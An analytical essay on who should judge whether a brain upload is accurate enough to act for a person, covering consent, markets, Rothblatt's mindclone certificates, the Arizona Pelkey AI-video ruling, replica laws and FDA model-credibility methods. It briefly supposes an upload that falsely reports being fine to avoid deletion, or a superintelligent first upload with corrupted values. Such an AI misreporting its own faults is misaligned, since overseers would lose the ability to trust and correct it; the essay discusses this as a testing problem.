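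## Who should decide that a simulation is good enough?

Before an upload takes over a person's affairs, someone must decide how closely it matches the original, how much risk its users should accept, whether it may act in that person's name, and whether people owe it protection for its own sake. These are separate decisions. A neuroscientist may be good at judging the match but has no authority to decide whether a bank must honour the upload's signature, which is a question for a judge, who can't interpret a brain scan.

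### The original, the upload and the family

The person being uploaded has the strongest claim to choose which losses are acceptable, because it is her brain and nobody else can say whether she would rather keep her patience or her ability to speak Italian. But she has to consent before the scan, when there is no result to inspect. She can approve a method, set conditions and name someone to check that they are met. If the scan destroys her brain, she will never see the result. If she survives, she can question the upload, though she might prefer an obedient copy to an accurate one. She also can't consent for other people, whose secrets are in her memory too. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy suggest asking her close relations for informed consent as well.

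The upload can tell testers things that no instrument can measure, such as that it feels pain, has lost its memories of a year of childhood, or can't bear its surroundings. It would be unfair not to hear it, since it may be deleted if it fails. But the fault being tested for may itself make the upload say that it is fine, and even a sound upload has a strong motive to say so. Its complaints are better evidence than its assurances, because it usually gains nothing by inventing a defect.

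Relatives and friends might notice that a copy's joke is out of character long before a psychologist would. But they may want the copy to pass because they miss the person, or to fail because they stand to inherit. They also know less than they think, since surrogates wrongly predict about a third of patients' treatment choices. It makes more sense for them to give evidence than to decide.

### Makers, markets and minimum standards

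The company that makes an upload knows which shortcuts it took, but it wants to sell the result. Linssen and Koene, who assume for the sake of argument that uploading will work, expect competing operators to offer tiers of service at different prices. A tier might specify which biological mechanisms the model includes, how fast it runs, how often it is backed up and how well it is protected from computer viruses. Customers would weigh these differently, as people now have different standards for their diets. Competition could also bring prices down.

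Linssen and Koene see serious dangers in such a market. People who could afford only a low tier might live with mental or physical impairments, and some cheap designs might cause mental disorders that don't exist in nature. Richer uploads could buy more speed and outcompete poorer ones in business. An upload that depended on one operator's hardware might be unable to switch operators.

Markets also work badly when customers can't judge what they are buying. Here the original chooses the tier that the upload will live with, and a fault that changed what the upload wanted could leave it satisfied. The tier could also change later. Linssen and Koene point out that an operator could easily swap all the neurons of one type for a simpler or more detailed version while the upload was running. An upload that passed its tests at one setting might spend most of its life at another, so any approval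 would have to cover the settings too.

Linssen and Koene want clear liability for defects that arise during uploading and for damage caused by running someone at low fidelity for too long. This would give operators a reason to be careful, but only about faults that are discovered. Suppose a cheaper tier saves the operator £10,000 per upload and adds a 1% risk of a serious fault. If every fault were discovered, damages of more than £1 million per fault would make the cheaper tier unprofitable. If only one in ten were discovered, damages would have to exceed £10 million. Faults that alter a user's character are among the hardest to discover, so liability would probably deter them least, even though users most need protection from them.

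Linssen and Koene propose legal minimums for fidelity, backups and virus protection, comparable to human rights, and a right for uploads to own the hardware they run on. They want legal and ethical standards to recommend a minimum set of tests. A high minimum could leave a dying person who can't afford it with no upload at all, which she might think worse than a flawed one. An upload could also get a good overall score and still lack a conscience, so it would be better to prohibit particular faults, such as constant pain or a large loss of concern for others.

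An AI that carried out the upload could examine far more of the brain than any human inspector could. But in the problem Yudkowsky posed, the AI has only the standard its operators give it, and they can't define an adequate simulation without saying what they value. Letting the AI decide would therefore mean letting its operators decide. They would also be setting the standard for a program they intended to use, perhaps to gain a decisive influence over everyone else's future.

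### Rothblatt's certificates for mindclones

The entrepreneur and lawyer Martine Rothblatt would give the decision to a government agency advised by experts. She proposes in *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010) that this agency issue identity documents to "mindclones", software copies of people built from their stored records. These are records-based models, though she expects them to be conscious. A mindclone would need three things to get its document:

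- The original swears that, for at least a year, the mindclone has shown the same personality, memories, feelings and values as she has.
- The records and the software meet minimum standards. The agency would certify the software as safe and effective, as governments do with medicines.
- One or more psychologists, after perhaps an hour a week with both of them for a year, confirm that the two share an identity. Rothblatt says the agency "may well" require this.

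The scheme's best feature is that the original suffers if her oath is false, because she has to accept any penalties the mindclone incurs as her own. She therefore has good reason to reject a copy that lies or steals. A manufacturer that guaranteed a copy would rarely risk as much.

The psychologists' year of sessions would provide less assurance. Even if all 52 hour-long sessions went perfectly, the psychologists could be 95% confident only that a fault would appear in fewer than about one session in 18. Rothblatt (2008) had earlier suggested using two separate teams of two psychologists and requiring a "probability correlation" of 0.8 between them. If this means that the teams must agree in 80% of cases, the standard is far too easy to meet. Two teams that each approved nine out of ten copies at random would agree 82% of the time. Requiring a true correlation of 0.8 would rule out this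 chance agreement, but both teams could still miss the same fault.

Her proposal also makes a copy's protection depend on its resemblance to the original. A conscious copy that failed the test would be its creator's responsibility, like a child, and killing it would be murder. If it was unclear whether a being qualified for full rights, a panel of psychologists and medical ethicists would decide, and a being that felt trapped by its creator could appeal to it online. But if a certified mindclone later broke down, its original could have it painlessly terminated, because in Rothblatt's view the two are one person. The more successful copy would therefore have less protection, which seems wrong because a copy with all of someone's memories can presumably suffer as much as one with half.

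Rothblatt (2009) offers a better model for moral status, one that doesn't require new digital people to resemble anyone. She compares them to immigrants. They would be free to live, work and save, would have the right to due process, and could earn citizenship by showing over time that they wanted and deserved it.

### The video of Christopher Pelkey

No court has had to judge an upload, but one has ruled on a much cruder simulation of a dead man. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother forgave the killer in words she had written. According to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey and the video came last. It opened with a statement that the figure was an AI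 recreation. News-Press NOW reported that Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI", called the forgiveness genuine, and found that it reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available. The prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

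Lang had compared the video with what Pelkey's family and friends had told him. This was almost worthless as a check, because Pelkey's sister had written the script and it was bound to fit the family's picture of her brother. An upload's makers could create the same problem by using relatives' memories to fill gaps in a scan and then asking those relatives whether the result seemed right.

When Horcasitas appealed, the state and Pelkey's family replied that the video was clearly credited to Pelkey's sister and was like any other video shown at sentencing (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable because Pelkey and his sister had been close and it was consistent with something he had written.

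On 30 September 2026, three appeal judges upheld the conviction but cancelled the sentence. They allowed the real footage of Pelkey that Wales had included, but held that the AI-generated part was unreliable because it presented Wales's beliefs about what Pelkey would have said as his own voice and opinions. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that disclosing the use of AI did not fix this problem. Because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, he had to show "fundamental error", a demanding standard, and the judges found that he had. They could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it had played a part.

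The appeal judges objected that the video turned a sister's opinion into a victim's testimony, so they did not have to decide whether Pelkey would really have forgiven his killer. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that Pelkey's sister, Wales, is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing, before the same judge. Requiring that the words be presented as hers is a sensible standard for a court, because a judge who hears a sister speaking can allow for her grief and her hopes.

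It is less clear how the standard would apply to a better simulation. A model trained on Pelkey's own messages would depend less on his sister's imagination, but he would still never have said the words. An upload could answer questions under cross-examination, which the video could not, and its lawyers might argue that it was Pelkey. The ruling settles neither case and is a precedent only in Arizona.

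### What legislators have regulated

American laws on digital replicas mostly regulate consent rather than accuracy. California defines a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or appearance that others can readily identify. Its law AB 1836, in force since January 2025, generally requires permission from a dead celebrity's heirs or other rights holders before anyone uses a replica in a film or recording. It makes exceptions for purposes such as news and satire. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices against unauthorised imitation and unauthorised use of real recordings.

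Laws like these let heirs approve a replica that misrepresents the dead person's opinions and forbid one that is perfectly accurate. That may be reasonable for a film, since audiences don't usually rely on an actor's replica to make decisions for them. But a family's permission to use someone's face is not evidence that a simulation would decide as that person would have. An upload that communicated only by text also might not count as a replica under these laws.

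Another California law, AB 2602, is more useful as a model because it limits vague consent. It makes a contract clause unenforceable if the clause lets a replica do work the person would otherwise have done herself, doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and was agreed to without a lawyer or union representing her. Similarly, if someone agreed to an upload that would advise her daughter, that would not count as consent to one that ran her company.

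Idaho and Utah have denied AI legal personhood without testing any particular system. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes the reasons given. Idaho's included protecting human rights and individual accountability and avoiding confusion in courts and contracts, while a Utah legislator argued that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Legislators are entitled to decide who can own property or sue, and a clear rule prevents companies from using their software to avoid responsibility. But neither state's legislators had an upload to examine. If a court treated an upload as AI, the upload would be denied personhood however closely it resembled the original and however much it could suffer.

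### How a medical regulator accepts a model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already decides whether some simulations are good enough to rely on. A company might submit a computer model as part of its evidence that an artificial heart valve won't crack. The FDA's guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) sets no universal pass mark. The company states the question it wants to answer and the model's "context of use", which is its exact role in answering that question. The company then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do, and riskier uses require stronger evidence.

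The same method could help to set standards for uploads:

| Use of the upload | Influence on the decision | Harm from a mistake | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding the family of old recipes | High | Low | Relatives try it out |
| One of ten advisers on a company merger | Low | High | Independent tests of knowledge and honesty |
| Sole manager of the original's estate | High | High | Long independent tests, with power to suspend it |

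The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or known biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. An emulation would therefore be closer to the models it covers than a model trained on someone's emails would be. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar approach for AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The draft guidance also starts from a stated use, and assesses risk by how much the model influences a decision and what would happen if that decision were wrong.

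This arrangement has two advantages over Rothblatt's identity document. The company has to produce the evidence, but an agency that earns nothing from sales decides whether it is enough. Acceptance for one use also doesn't carry over to another, whereas an identity document would let a mindclone act as the original in every part of life.

The FDA can also draw on decades of experience with broken valves and other failed devices, while a regulator of uploads would start with no failures to learn from. A bigger difference is that the FDA's method measures only the danger to patients. An upload might itself need protection, and a regulator concerned only with the people using it could approve one that worked reliably but was miserable.

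### When society accepts the copy

Perhaps no institution will make the final decision, and an upload will count as the original person once enough people treat it as that person. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, argue that personal identity is in large part a social construction. They contrast a wristwatch, which would remain a watch if the society that made it collapsed, with a prime minister, who holds office only as long as people accept the procedure that put her there. Much of what we call a person's identity, including her job, marriage and property, also depends on other people's acceptance.

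Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. When a Dalai Lama dies, his followers look for a child in whom he has been reborn. They may test whether a child recognises the dead man's possessions and friends. They then bring up the chosen child in the old Dalai Lama's traditions and tell him about his earlier life. He learns to behave as they expect, which seems to confirm that they chose correctly. Without assuming that reincarnation is real, Bamford and Danaher use the case to show that a society can transfer an identity from one body to another through shared belief and training.

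They also think that part of a person's identity is stored in other people. Someone with severe amnesia can often resume her old life because her family reminds her who she is, but if nobody knows her, she may have to start a new one. On this view, there is no absolute test of a successful upload. Success would depend on how well the person's social connections survived and on whether other people were willing to believe that the person had survived.

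Bamford and Danaher disagree about how much identity depends on social conditions. One holds that there is no objective truth about which identity belongs to which human, only beliefs about it. The other thinks social conditions matter a great deal but may not be everything, because a hermit who had lived alone since birth would still have some identity, though a very limited one.

Bamford and Danaher's argument is convincing about legal and social roles but much less convincing about character. If a woman's employer, bank and daughter all accept the upload, it has her job, her account and her place in the family. But if a skew in serotonin has made the upload callous, it will be just as callous after everyone agrees that it is her. Bamford and Danaher mention that supporters could either solve the technical problems or promote the idea to the public, and only the first would make a copy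 more accurate. They also expect people to accept a copy more readily if it has a similar body and appears soon after the original's death. Makers could provide both without making the copy any more honest.

Friends who accept an upload as the original person can change it by doing so. They will correct its memories and expect it to keep the original person's promises, which may make it more like that person. Testers should finish their first checks before this happens, because afterwards they will struggle to tell which similarities came from the scan and which came from the friends.

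### Dividing the decision

No single candidate is a good judge of everything, so it would be safer to split the decision.

| Decision | Who should make it | Basis | Who should not make it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely the upload matches the original | Independent testers with access to the maker's data | Records and test results from before the scan | The maker or the family |
| How much risk is acceptable | The people who would bear the harm, or a regulator on their behalf | A stated use and the cost of mistakes | Anyone who profits from approval |
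| Whether it may act for the original | The original in advance, with courts enforcing her limits | Specific written consent | The upload |
| What protection it deserves | Legislatures, with advice from scientists and philosophers | Its capacity to suffer and its own wishes | Its owner or the original |

The testers would report how the upload differed from the original without declaring it fit for every purpose. If they found it slower and slightly less patient, a regulator could approve it to work as an archivist but not as a nurse. A court could refuse to let even an excellent copy sell the original's house if the original had never agreed to it.

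Legislatures would have to act before testing begins, because tests could harm a conscious upload while its claim to protection was still undecided. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement on which mental capacity gives a being moral status. The cautious answer would be provisional protection, which need not include any right to act as the original person.

### Choosing whom to upload first

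The original person's consent is not enough if her upload will have power over people who never agreed to it. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy set out a detailed procedure for choosing the first person to upload. They expect the first upload to become superintelligent and compare the choice to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have".

They would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. After rejecting the obviously unsuitable, they would give the rest a long set of tests of personality, values and intelligence, made a little tedious to discourage the half-hearted. The best candidates would then live with one another and with the researchers for as long as the project could afford. This would show the researchers how the candidates normally behave, and give the candidates time to withdraw. The ideal candidate would be kind, content, good with people and not much interested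 in power.

They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for a violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including bipolar disorder. They would also bar the project's staff and their families, as the Human Genome Project barred staff of participating laboratories from donating DNA. Staff might feel pressured to volunteer, and their colleagues could not judge them objectively.

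Observing candidates for months is better than trusting an interview, but someone who badly wanted power could behave well for that long. The tedious tests might favour such people, since they would remove candidates who have little desire to be uploaded, some of whom might be the safest choices. Excluding people by diagnosis is also crude, because it would reject many honest people with bipolar disorder and miss many dangerous people who have no diagnosis.

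Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy assume that the upload will be indistinguishable from the original brain. If it isn't, choosing an exceptionally good person to upload offers little protection. They would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one goes wrong. Suppose there are five, each with a 1% chance of corrupted values. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupted is about 1 in 100,000. But if the 1% is the chance that the uploading method corrupts everyone, that chance is 1 in 100. Choosing people from different countries would not protect against a fault in the software they share.

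The procedure also leaves the final choice to the research team. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy advise against a popular election, though they think one may work for a country with checks on its leaders' power. They have a point, since voters would know little about the candidates' private conduct and might choose a celebrity. But researchers have no obvious right to choose a ruler for everyone else, and their preference for AI safety researchers would favour people much like themselves.

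A fairer procedure would let experts remove unsuitable candidates and have a publicly accountable body choose from the rest. A separate group would need to test the finished uploads, because people who had spent years choosing a candidate would be reluctant to admit that her copy had failed. That group would also have to decide before the uploads gained any power, while it could still enforce a refusal.
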